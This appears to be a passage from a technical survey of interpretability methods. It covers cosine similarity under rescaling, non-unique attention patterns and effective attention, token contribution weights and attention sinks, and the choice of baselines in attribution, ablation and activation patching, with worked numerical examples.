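Stretching the user vectors by a diagonal matrix D and the item vectors by D⁻¹ leaves the product ABᵀ unchanged. The first objective depends on A and B only through that product, so every D gives an equally good solution with different cosines. In one special case, one choice of D makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0. The second objective penalizes the two sets of vectors separately, which determines D and makes the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique cosines are the best measure of similarity.

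*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues in reply that the problem comes from the training objective, not from cosines. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, the vectors can no longer be stretched arbitrarily, because a stretch would generally change their lengths. Normalizing the vectors after training does not solve the problem, because the arbitrary stretch has already changed their directions.

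This is right in most cases, but the proof has a gap. Suppose all the item vectors are of the form (±1, ±1)/√2. Multiplying the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 keeps their lengths at 1, but raises the cosine between (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 from 0 to 0.5. No such stretch exists when there are many items pointing in varied directions. The reply also stretches two item vectors and claims that their inner product stays the same, but in the earlier example it goes from 0 to 8. The inner product between a user and an item does stay the same, because the two stretch in opposite ways.

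RMSNorm similarly protects cosines in a transformer's residual stream, since it rules out unequal stretches, but that doesn't make the cosines informative. Adding a shared outlier coordinate of 20 to the two perpendicular vectors gives (1, 1, 20) and (1, −1, 20), which have a cosine of 0.995. If the next normalization layer scales the coordinates by 1, 1 and 0.006, the cosine falls to about 0.007. Rotations change neither figure, so the researcher still has to decide whether to compare the vectors before or after scaling.

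### A metric based on the model's outputs

One way to choose a measure of similarity is to base it on how the model uses its vectors. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, apply the causal inner product, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024. For two directions u and v in the space of unembedding vectors, it is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. If a linear map D changes all these vectors, Σ becomes DΣDᵀ and the D's cancel. Suppose the vocabulary consists of four tokens with the vectors (±1, ±1), so that Σ is the identity matrix. The causal inner product of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is then 1 − 1 = 0. After the stretch by 3, Σ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, and the product of (3, 1) and (3, −1) is 9/9 − 1 = 0 again.

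Many other inner products would also be unaffected by the stretch, such as one based on the covariance of activations. The argument for this one rests on further assumptions. One is that a concept, such as whether a word is English or French, can be treated as a variable that can be changed while everything else stays fixed. Another is that each concept corresponds to one direction. Two concepts are causally separable if changing one doesn't affect the other, and the inner product should make their directions perpendicular. The covariance normally gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, as centring the unembedding does.

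Marinov and colleagues tested the idea on three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 28 contrasts between pairs of languages. They estimated each direction from translated word pairs, which only approximate a change of language with everything else fixed. Contrasts with no language in common mostly had products near zero. This is only weak support by itself, because dividing out the covariance in a high-dimensional space can make unrelated directions nearly perpendicular anyway. The exceptions are more informative because they tended to involve related languages.

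### How much linear freedom a transformer has

Some papers go further and treat activations as defined only up to an invertible linear map. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) applied such a map to the activations entering the final linear classifier of each of two small image networks, and multiplied the classifier's weights by the inverse. The predictions didn't change, but with the strongest maps, which stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, about 37% of images in the second network got a different nearest neighbour by cosine similarity.

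The experiment confirms the claim at a point where the next step is linear, which is where it has to hold. If an activation function comes just before that point, the rewritten network also needs an extra matrix, because changing the existing weights couldn't produce the stretched activations. Cain acknowledges that normalization and residual connections may restrict the choice of coordinates in larger transformers. They do, and so do other parts:

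| Vectors | Exact changes of coordinates |
|---|---|
| Residual stream without normalization | Any invertible map, shared by all layers |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, scales folded | Rotations and one overall positive scale |
| Values in a head | Any invertible map |
| Queries and keys without RoPE | Any invertible map, with the matching inverse |
| Queries and keys with RoPE | One rotation and one scale per pair of entries |
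| ReLU neurons | Reordering and positive scaling |
| GELU neurons | Reordering |

The 2023 study made the same overstatement. It claimed that applying any full-rank linear map to the residual stream would leave the model's function unchanged, but it tested only rotations. Cain's warning about cosines therefore applies fully to a head's values, but not to the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm.

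### Rotations between separately trained models

A rotation might make the activations of two models similar even when the models were trained from different random starting values and so are not mathematically equivalent. McCann (2026) tested this in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* on nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, and on tiny transformers that check sequences of brackets.

McCann used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), models trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned list. An SAE scores 1 if it reconstructs the activations perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting their average. An SAE trained on one Pythia model scored below 0 on another model's activations in all but the early layers. McCann ran both models on the same text and found the rotation that brought the second model's activations closest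 to the first's. After this rotation, the same SAE scored between 0.85 and 0.99.

McCann concludes from this that the models compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream, but the evidence supports only a weaker claim. On the tiny transformers, the SAEs also scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, so a high score may only mean that R aligns the covariances. R looked like a random rotation and was no closer than chance to a reordering of the axes, but fitting a rotation between two unrelated sets of random vectors would give the same result.

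Another result is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Before any rotation was applied, the features of SAEs trained on different Pythia models had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 with their best matches. A random rotation in 512 dimensions turns most directions nearly perpendicular to their original orientation, so the best matches should have been far worse.

McCann's comparison of the weights is the clearest evidence that these are different models. McCann searched for the combination of rotations, reorderings and rescalings that best turned one tiny transformer's weights into another's. If one model were an exact rewriting of the other, a perfect search would bring the error to zero. The mean squared error in the worst-matching weight matrix was still 0.26 to 0.30, above the preset limit of 0.001. An imperfect search could account for some of that error, but the models also responded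 differently to ablations, which don't depend on the choice of coordinates. The effects of ablating a component in one model correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 with the effects in the other, although most pairs of models gave nearly identical answers.

The features didn't respond to the same text either. In the Pythia models, rotation raised the average correlation between a feature's activity in one model and in another from almost 0 to between 0.25 and 0.44. At any point in the network, at most about half the features reached 0.5. Someone who uses R to transfer a feature's label to another model should therefore check what the feature responds to there.

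## Different attention patterns with the same head output

Suppose an attention head reads three tokens whose values are 1, 2 and 3. If it attends only to the middle token, it outputs 2. It also outputs 2 if it splits its attention equally between the first and last tokens. One researcher could explain the output by saying that the head attends to the middle of the text, and another by saying that it attends to the ends.

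Softmax never gives an attention weight of exactly zero, so a real head can only come close to these patterns. But (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) and (0.49, 0.02, 0.49) also give exactly 2, so the pattern can still change without changing the output. This differs from scaling the queries up and the keys down by the same factor, which changes the head's parameters but not its attention pattern.

### Changes that leave the output alone

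Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, worked out when this can happen. Let T be a table with one row per token, containing the vector the head would write if it attended only to that token. If A is the table of attention weights, the head's output is AT. Adding a change Ã to the weights makes no difference if ÃT = 0, because

(A + Ã)T = AT + ÃT = AT

The possible rows of Ã form the left null space of T, whose dimension is the sequence length minus the rank of T. The rank can't exceed the number of entries in the head's value vectors. So whenever the text has more tokens than a value vector has entries, some changes to the weights don't affect the output. In the example, the length is 3 and the rank is 1, so the null space has two dimensions. One change that leaves the output the same is (1, −2, 1), since 1 − 4 + 3 = 0.

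The new weights must also be non-negative and sum to 1. The sum condition removes at most one dimension from the space of changes that preserve the output. Non-negativity limits only the size of the change, because a small enough change keeps every weight positive. With value vectors of 64 entries, other valid patterns therefore exist for any text of more than 65 tokens.

Patterns with the same output may all be nearly the same, however. The pattern (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) outputs 1.03, and the only other patterns with that output lie between (0.97, 0.03, 0) and (0.985, 0, 0.015). In all of them, the head attends almost entirely to the first token. Attention to the middle token is harder to determine from the output because an equal mix of the other two values equals the middle token's value.

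On short prompts, a head's output usually determines its attention pattern. The "Mary and John" sentence has 14 tokens and GPT-2 small's values have 64 entries, so two patterns can't give the same output unless the values are linearly dependent. On long prompts, different patterns can give the same output. Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference Time Context Sparsity* that distinguishing all patterns over a million tokens would take vectors with about a million entries. *Value-aware Approximate Attention* (2021) notes that some pattern over at most d + 1 tokens always reproduces the output exactly, where d is the number of entries in a value. For example, if a head with 128-entry values spreads its attention over a 100,000-token document, some pattern over at most 129 of those tokens gives the same output.

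### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the attention weights that does not affect the head's output. The result, effective attention, is the raw attention minus its projection onto the left null space of T. Two patterns with the same output on the same text always have the same effective attention. In the example, both patterns become (1/7, 2/7, 3/7), which still gives an output of 2.

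Brunner and colleagues compared raw and effective attention in BERT, a 2018 language model whose value vectors have 64 entries, using Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. The two were identical below 64 tokens, but beyond that their correlation fell as passages got longer. Raw attention peaked at BERT's sentence-separator marker in the middle layers and at periods and commas in the last few, while effective attention had neither peak. In one head on one passage, attention to the marker at the start of the text also disappeared in effective attention, though Brunner and colleagues warned against generalizing from this example.

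In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) repeated the comparison between standard and effective attention on five text classification datasets. Under effective attention, the separator and punctuation received less weight on most of the datasets, but the start marker did not. Attention maps with mainly vertical stripes, which mostly come from attention to the markers, fell from 27.9% to 11.5% of the total in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Sun and Marasović recommended effective attention for studying transformers because it is the part that contributes to the output.

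The example gives a reason to doubt that. If the head attends only to the middle token, effective attention still gives the most weight to the third token, which the head ignores. Setting the third value to zero would leave the head's output at 2, but the effective weights would give 2 − 9/7 = 5/7. Effective attention is a good test of whether two patterns have the same output on a given text, but a poor guide to which tokens that output depends on.

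### Patterns a head could actually produce

In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues objected that Brunner and colleagues had considered only how a head uses its attention pattern, not how it computes that pattern from queries and keys. With 64-entry keys, the table of attention scores has a rank of at most 64, and many alternative patterns would need a higher rank. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a small transformer on film reviews and built 1,000 alternative patterns for each of a set of reviews 66 to 128 tokens long. Every alternative needed scores of a higher rank than the head could produce.

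This shows a gap in the original proof, but it doesn't show that attention patterns are unique. Bhardwaj and colleagues generated the alternatives at random, and a random pattern will almost certainly need a high rank even if many others don't. In the three-token example, reachable alternatives are easy to find. If the keys are the single numbers 0, 1 and 0, a query of 4.6 gives roughly (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), and a query of −3.2 gives roughly (0.49, 0.02, 0.49).

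Counting the free numbers suggests the same for longer texts. With 128 tokens, a table of scores with rank 64 has 12,288 free numbers, and softmax removes at most 128 of them. The head's outputs contain only 8,192 numbers, too few to distinguish all the patterns that queries and keys could produce. Bhardwaj and colleagues still call the weights prone to non-uniqueness. One of their remedies is to give each value at least as many entries as the longest text has tokens. This didn't reduce accuracy on their classification tasks, but it is hardly practical for a million-token prompt.

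Effective attention weights can be negative and needn't sum to 1. Naim and Asher (2024) argue in *On explaining with attention matrices* that this makes them hard to interpret as a mixture of tokens. Their "efficient attention" removes only the invisible changes that sum to zero, so both patterns in the example become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is a valid attention pattern. Moving a value bias out of the head can change effective attention but not efficient attention.

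Efficient attention can be negative. With the same three values, the ordinary pattern (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) becomes about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15), so Naim and Asher's claimed proof that efficient attention is never negative must contain an error. They also report that swapping in efficient attention barely changed the predictions of small text classifiers. Any change must come from rounding, because the swap does not change the attention layer's output.

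### Telling patterns apart with other inputs

The result of Brunner and colleagues concerns one text at a time. Two heads with different attention patterns but the same output on one text can give different outputs on another. For example, if the middle value changes from 2 to 5 and the keys stay the same, the head with the pattern (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) outputs 4.94, and the one with (0.49, 0.02, 0.49) outputs 2.06.

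Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, prove a general version for a single attention layer that outputs one number. If we merge heads that share the same query–key product and drop any whose contributions cancel, the layer's outputs on all three-token inputs determine the product for every remaining head. That product determines the head's attention pattern on text of any length.

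They also describe a way to recover the heads by feeding the layer one altered token followed by m copies of another token. A head gives the altered token a weight of r/(m + r), where r depends on that head's scores, so varying m separates the heads' contributions. For H heads and d-dimensional token vectors, the method requires 4Hd² − 2H + 1 outputs, or about 28 million for a layer the size of GPT-2 small's. It also requires exact outputs and arbitrary input vectors, but a language model normally accepts only the tokens in its vocabulary.

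Attention patterns are harder to recover from a model's outputs when the model has more layers. *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) studies stacks of single-head attention layers with no MLPs or residual connections. For almost all weights, the function from inputs to outputs determines every layer's attention scores. But if one layer makes all the token vectors equal, the later layers' patterns have no effect on the outputs and can't be recovered from them. The evidence in the outputs can also be extremely faint. With four softmax layers, the last layer's scores don't affect any of the output's derivatives of order below 55 at the zero input.

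So the original result holds only on a single long text, where a head's output doesn't determine its attention pattern. Researchers rarely need to infer the pattern from the output, though, because they can record it while the model runs. The recorded pattern is a fact about the model's activations, even though other patterns would produce the same output, but it doesn't establish how much each token influenced that output.

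### From attention to influence

A head can give most of its attention to a token that contributes nothing to its output. In a two-token text, if a head gives 90% of its attention to a token with value 0 and 10% to a token with value 10, its output is 1, all of it from the second token. *Beyond Sparse Weights* (2026) distinguishes four things that people often conflate, none of which guarantees the next: how many large weights a pattern has, how much of the attention they cover, how much of the output they reproduce, and whether the task depends on that output.

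Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured the difference in current language models. Their score for a token is

contribution = attention weight × (size of value / size of output) × cosine between value and output

Here the value is the token's row of T, and the output is the whole attention layer's output. The contributions sum to 1 over all heads and tokens, and a token's contribution is negative if its value points against the output. In the three-token example, attending to the middle gives contributions of (0, 1, 0) and attending to the ends gives (1/4, 0, 3/4), so this score distinguishes the two patterns.

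They then asked how much of the variation in contributions each ingredient explains in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters:

| Ingredients | All tokens | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 5.5% | 7.9% | 44.9% |
| Attention weight × relative size of value | 48.9% | 15.7% | 57.9% |
| Attention weight × cosine | 30.5% | 61.1% | 83.4% |
| Relative size of value × cosine | 2.0% | 72.5% | 2.1% |

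Attention alone is a very poor guide to the first token's contribution and a mediocre one for the rest. These figures only compare one internal measure with another, so Cunningham and Muça Cirone also tested the effect on predictions. In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they ranked tokens by several measures and set the values of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero. Contribution weights were the best measure for identifying which removals would hurt predictions, and raw attention was the worst.

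The contributions are still only one way of dividing the head's output among positions, and they depend on what counts as zero. If moving a value bias out of the head changed the values from 1, 2 and 3 to 0, 1 and 2, then with equal attention to the first and last positions, the three positions' shares of the output would change from (1/4, 0, 3/4) to (0, 0, 1).

### Attention to the first token

The first token matters in these figures because models attend to it heavily. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of Llama 405B's attention on a typical prompt goes to the start marker. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's values are much smaller than those of other tokens, so attending to it adds little. Barbero and colleagues describe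 a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to the start marker otherwise. The apostrophe has the largest value and the marker has the smallest, so the head does almost nothing unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

Whether a sink with a value of zero influences the output depends on the test. Suppose the sink gets 80% of the attention and a token with value 4 gets the other 20%, so the output is 0.8. Setting the sink's value to zero changes nothing, because it is already zero. But deleting the sink from the text makes softmax give all the attention to the other token, which raises the output to 4, so by this test the sink was cutting the output by four fifths. When Barbero and colleagues deleted the start marker from Gemma 7B's input, attention spread more evenly over the other tokens, and changing one word in the prompt had a much larger effect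 on the model's internal vectors.

Real sinks don't have values of exactly zero, either. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's values towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's predictions got steadily worse. Those values tend to point away from the other tokens' values, with an average cosine of about −0.2, and Cunningham and Muça Cirone think the sink cancels some of the noise that builds up from many small attention weights. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes sinks with small values, which have little influence, from those with large values, which can dominate a head's output.

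Those small weights matter more in some models than in others. Joshi and colleagues restricted 20 models to their most-attended tokens during text generation. With about one token in 50, Qwen3.5-27B stayed within about two points of its normal scores on retrieval, mathematics and coding tasks, even though cutting off the other tokens generally changes what the heads output. The much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 60 to 38 on a set of long-document tasks. A method that chooses tokens partly at random recovered nearly all of that loss with equally few tokens, so the loss probably came from always leaving out low-weight tokens, which seem to matter together even if few of them matter alone.

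## Choosing the reference point for an attribution

Every contribution is a difference between what the model did and what it would have done under some alternative, called the baseline, which the researcher has to choose. For example, an attention sink can look irrelevant or influential depending on whether the researcher zeroes its value or deletes the token.

Three formulas are common for dividing an output f(x) among the inputs x₁, …, xₙ:

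gradient times input: xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

integrated gradients: (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Shapley value: Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The first formula implicitly uses zero as its baseline, because xᵢ is the distance from zero. In the second, x′ is the baseline, and α moves the input from x′ to x along a straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues show why a single gradient isn't enough with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input attributes nothing to x, although the output is 1 higher than at x = 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives 2 × ½ = 1, because the slope is 1 along half of the path and 0 along the rest.

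In the Shapley value, S runs over all sets of inputs that leave out input i. The term v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S keep their actual values, so the researcher has to decide what to replace the other inputs with. The fraction in front is the share of input orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

### Shifting the data and the baseline

Suppose a model computes f(x) = 2x. At x = 1 the output is 2, and gradient times input gives x a credit of 2. If we add 3 to every input, much like converting Celsius to kelvin, and subtract 6 from the model's bias to compensate, the same example becomes x = 4 and the output is still 2 × 4 − 6 = 2. But gradient times input now gives x a credit of 4 × 2 = 8.

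Integrated gradients has the same problem if the baseline stays at 0. It gives (1 − 0) × 2 = 2 in the first version and (4 − 0) × 2 = 8 in the second. If the baseline moves with the data, from 0 to 3, the second credit becomes (4 − 3) × 2 = 2 and the two versions agree.

Implementation invariance doesn't cover this case, because the two models are different functions of their raw inputs and match only when each receives data in its own encoding. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) therefore proposed a separate requirement, input invariance, under which an explanation should stay the same when a change to the data and a matching change to the model leave the predictions unchanged. If the data are shifted by a vector m, the matching change replaces a first-layer neuron's bias b₁ with b₂ = b₁ − wᵀm.

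In one experiment, two versions of a network that recognizes handwritten digits were both 98.3% accurate. One took pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other took values from −1 to 0. The raw gradients gave identical heatmaps for both versions, but gradient times input did not. Integrated gradients gave different heatmaps with a baseline of zeros, which is a black image in the first encoding and a white one in the second. The heatmaps were identical when the baseline was a black image in both encodings.

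A black baseline doesn't always shift with the data, however. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to every image and adjusted the biases to compensate, the checkerboard appeared in the heatmaps from integrated gradients with either baseline. They then chose a shift that would make gradient times input produce a hand-drawn cat for one particular digit, and integrated gradients also showed a cat. Of the attribution methods in the experiment, only PatternAttribution was unaffected. It takes its reference point from the covariance of the data, and adding a constant to the data doesn't change the covariance.

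These failures are easy to repair once one knows about the shift. For example, the average training image shifts by any constant added to the data, so integrated gradients from that baseline would have shown neither the checkerboard nor the cat. But this baseline gives no credit to a pixel that matches the average, just as a black baseline gives none to a black pixel, even if the model relies on that pixel being dark. Kindermans and colleagues also warn that this kind of repair could fail under other transformations. Recording brightness on a logarithmic scale, for instance, would bend the straight path that integrated gradients follows.

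### Two comparisons with the same result

Agreement between versions of a model doesn't determine which baseline to use in the first place. Suppose a cash machine pays out only if the customer has a card (x₁ = 1) and enters the right PIN (x₂ = 1), so f = x₁ · x₂. For a customer with both, integrated gradients and the Shapley value give the same credits:

| Baseline | Change in output | Credit to the card | Credit to the PIN |
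|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0): neither | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| (1, 0): card, wrong PIN | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1): PIN, no card | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The path from (0, 0) runs along x₁ = x₂ = α. The gradient for each input is α, which averages ½ over the path, so each input gets a credit of ½. On the path from (1, 0), the card doesn't change, so it gets no credit. None of the rows is wrong. A bank should use the second row to explain why this customer got money when a thief with a stolen card did not, and the first to compare the customer with a passer-by who has neither card nor PIN.

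When inputs are correlated, the Shapley value also depends on how the missing inputs are filled in. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes drawing their values independently of the known inputs from drawing values consistent with them. Suppose a model computes f = x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, with an average of 0. At (1, 1), independent replacement gives all the credit to x₁. With consistent replacement, knowing x₂ = 1 is enough to infer x₁ = 1, so each input gets ½. The second answer is reasonable if the question is which inputs carry information about the output, but misleading if the question is which inputs the model uses.

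Replacement words can also add effects of their own. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, studied the film review "plot is fun but confusing", which a classifier correctly labels negative. Keeping "is fun but" and replacing the other two words can give "practice is fun but brief", with a 51% probability of being negative. Putting "plot" back lowers that to 3%, so "plot" seems to count strongly against the negative label, although Lu ranks it as the second most important word for that label. Lu proposes choosing replacements that are uninformative about the label, so that p(y | x′ᵢ) = p(y). That's sensible, but Lu's ranking came from testing rankings that language researchers had suggested, and such tests usually need their own way of removing words, so the ranking isn't an independent standard.

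### What it means to remove a component

When a researcher ablates an attention head or a neuron, the replacement value is the baseline. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the main options. If A(x) is the component's output on input x, they are:

| Ablation | Replacement for A(x) | What it treats as absence |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | No output at all |
| Mean | Average of A over a set of inputs | The component's usual output |
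| Resample | A(x′) for a randomly drawn input x′ | An output unrelated to this input |
| Counterfactual | A(x′) for a matched input x′ | The output without one chosen detail |
| Optimal | The constant that keeps the loss lowest | The least harmful constant output |

The choice of ablation method can determine whether a component looks essential or useless. Suppose a component outputs 4 on half of the inputs and 6 on the other half, and the network passes the number on unchanged. The average squared error is 26 under zero ablation, 2 under resample ablation, and 1 under mean or optimal ablation, which both replace the output with 5. Now suppose the component outputs −1 or 1 equally often and a later layer squares it, so the result is always 1. Zero and mean ablation both insert 0, which the component never produces, and the error is 1. Resample ablation inserts −1 or 1 and causes no error.

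*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) prefers replacing activations with values from another input, citing an argument that zeros and averages take a model too far from activations that could really occur. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary, but uses zero ablation in its main experiments and repeats them with averages as a check.

Zero ablation is still useful for measuring the loss from deleting a component. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and the part that varies with the input. Mean ablation removes only the varying part, while zero ablation removes both. If a component outputs 5 on every input, only zero ablation shows any loss. As with a head's value bias, that loss matters mainly to someone who plans to delete the component.

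Li and Janson argue for optimal ablation by distinguishing deletion, which removes information about the input that later layers need, from spoofing, which inserts misleading information. For example, replacing a head's output with its output from a sentence about Anne can lead the model to behave as if Anne were in the current sentence. They want to measure deletion alone, so they look for the replacement that does the least harm without depending on the current input. A constant is always enough, because the loss from random replacements is an average of the losses from constants and can't be lower than the best of them. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task, the best constant caused about a ninth as much loss as zero did.

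Li and Janson attribute all of the extra loss under other methods to spoofing. That term fits poorly for the component that always outputs 5, because replacing its output with zero gives a squared error of 25 even though zero carries no false information about the input. The best constant is the right choice for their question, which is how well the model could have done without the component's information, but it doesn't predict what happens when someone removes the component.

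With counterfactual ablation, the baseline is a whole prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" reveals the components that deal with the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence reveals the ones that deal with the language. Comparing a prompt about Angela Merkel's country with one about Joe Biden's won't reveal the components that make the answer a country, because those components work the same way in both prompts. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often don't state the replacement value and the reference data explicitly.

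### Breaking a working run and restoring a broken one

Even with two fixed prompts, a researcher can patch in either direction. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt, where it shows the behavior, and inserts activations from the corrupted prompt to see which ones break the behavior. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and inserts clean activations to see which ones restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not symmetric.

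Suppose a component C works only if both A and B work, as in an AND gate. Noising, which breaks one component in a working run, identifies both A and B, because breaking either makes C fail. Denoising, which restores one component in a broken run, identifies neither, because the other is still broken. If C needs only one of the two, as in an OR gate, the results reverse. Breaking A does nothing because B still works, while restoring A is enough to restore C.

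| How C combines A and B | Loss from breaking A | Gain from restoring A | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| OR | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Average of the two | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley value, with the fully broken state as its baseline, averages the first two numbers. It gives A and B equal credit in every row, which hides whether the model needs both or can work with either one. The two separate tests are more informative than this equal split for describing a mechanism.

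Noising therefore tests whether a component is necessary for the behavior, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. A component can be sufficient in this sense and still depend on earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words matter. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, but only because the neuron's clean activation already reflects what the head copied.

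In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) run both noising and denoising and compare the connections each finds. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to what they call an ADDER gate, where contributions add up. The two procedures need comparable thresholds, because otherwise an ADDER connection can pass one test, fail the other and be mistaken for an AND or OR connection.

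They also show that the smallest circuit depends on the goal. Suppose a model's output is the sum of an AND gate and an OR gate, each with two inputs. The smallest set of connections that preserves the behavior includes both inputs of the AND gate and one input of the OR gate, while the smallest set whose removal destroys the behavior includes one input of the AND gate and both inputs of the OR gate. Most circuit-finding methods use noising and look for a small set that preserves the behavior, so they tend to leave out backup components, such as the heads that took over from the Name Movers in GPT-2 small.

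Testing one component at a time can also miss a mechanism, whether the test breaks components or restores them. Suppose C needs any two of three components. Breaking one leaves two, which is enough, and restoring one when all three are broken isn't enough. A researcher would have to patch pairs to find the mechanism, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of components.

### What a credit doesn't reveal about nearby inputs

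People often read a positive credit as a sign that increasing the input would increase the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can be no better than guessing for every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input gets the credit it would get from its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

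The theorem has two further conditions. Some of the baselines must lie outside the neighbourhood of the input that the user cares about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behavior inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behavior outside it, as reasonably large ReLU networks can. Then, for any test that uses only an input's credit to decide between two kinds of local behavior,

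specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting the behavior when it is present and specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly ruling it out. Flipping a coin achieves equality.

Two functions of one input show why. Let f(x) = x and g(x) = 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5), with an input of x = 1 and a baseline of 0. Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a credit of 1 for both. But at x = 1, f is increasing and g, which peaks at 0.5, is decreasing. If x were an applicant's income and the output a loan score, a higher income would help under f and hurt under g, yet the credit would be the same. Averaging over many baselines doesn't avoid this problem, since the theorem holds for any distribution of baselines that meets the conditions.

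Credits might be more reliable on real networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used the credits to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

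Integrated gradients meets both of the theorem's requirements, so Sarpong and Commey are wrong to describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. The credit of 1 correctly accounts for the difference between x = 1 and x = 0, but using it to predict what happens between x = 0.9 and x = 1.1 fails.

The theorem doesn't rule out every way of learning a model's local behavior. The credits reveal it for linear models, and the gradient reveals it for very small changes. For larger changes, one can run the model on many nearby inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for a model with ten inputs, whose output can't change faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a meaningful sensitivity more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different negative result, for simple functions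 of correlated inputs, so it credits groups of inputs. In the cash machine example, that would mean crediting the card and PIN together instead of splitting the credit between them.

### Making the baseline less arbitrary

The simplest response is to average over many baselines. Expected Gradients, for example, averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the data. This also deals with the problem of adding a constant, because the baselines shift with the data. Suppose the baselines are the cash machine's customers, spread equally over the four combinations of card and PIN. The average credit is then ⅜ for each input, and the credits sum to ¾ because a quarter of the baselines already produce a payout. If instead 90% of the baselines have a card and the wrong PIN and the rest have neither, the card gets 0.05 and the PIN gets 0.95. Averaging makes the result depend less on any single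 baseline, but the researcher still has to choose a population to compare with.

Another response is to define the baseline by the model's output. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) changes the image step by step until the classifier gives roughly equal probability to every class, and adds up gradients along the way. The predictions approximately follow the shortest path under a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. Taking the square roots of the probabilities puts every prediction on a sphere, where this path is an arc. With two classes, the halfway point on the path from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) is about (0.72, 0.28). On six image classifiers, the method did clearly better on one measure of attribution quality and was competitive on the others.

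An equal prediction is a natural meaning for "no information", but many inputs can produce one. If the cash machine accepted intermediate values, an output of one half could come from (1, ½), from (½, 1) or from about (0.71, 0.71). Integrated gradients from these points credits the card with 0, ½ and ¼ respectively. FRInGe's endpoint depends on the path it takes through the input space, and its steps depend partly on ordinary distance in that space. Measuring one input in different units could therefore change the answer. That matters less for pixels, which share a scale, than for income and age. The path may also stop before the prediction is fully equal, in which case the credits add up to the difference from the output at the stopping point.

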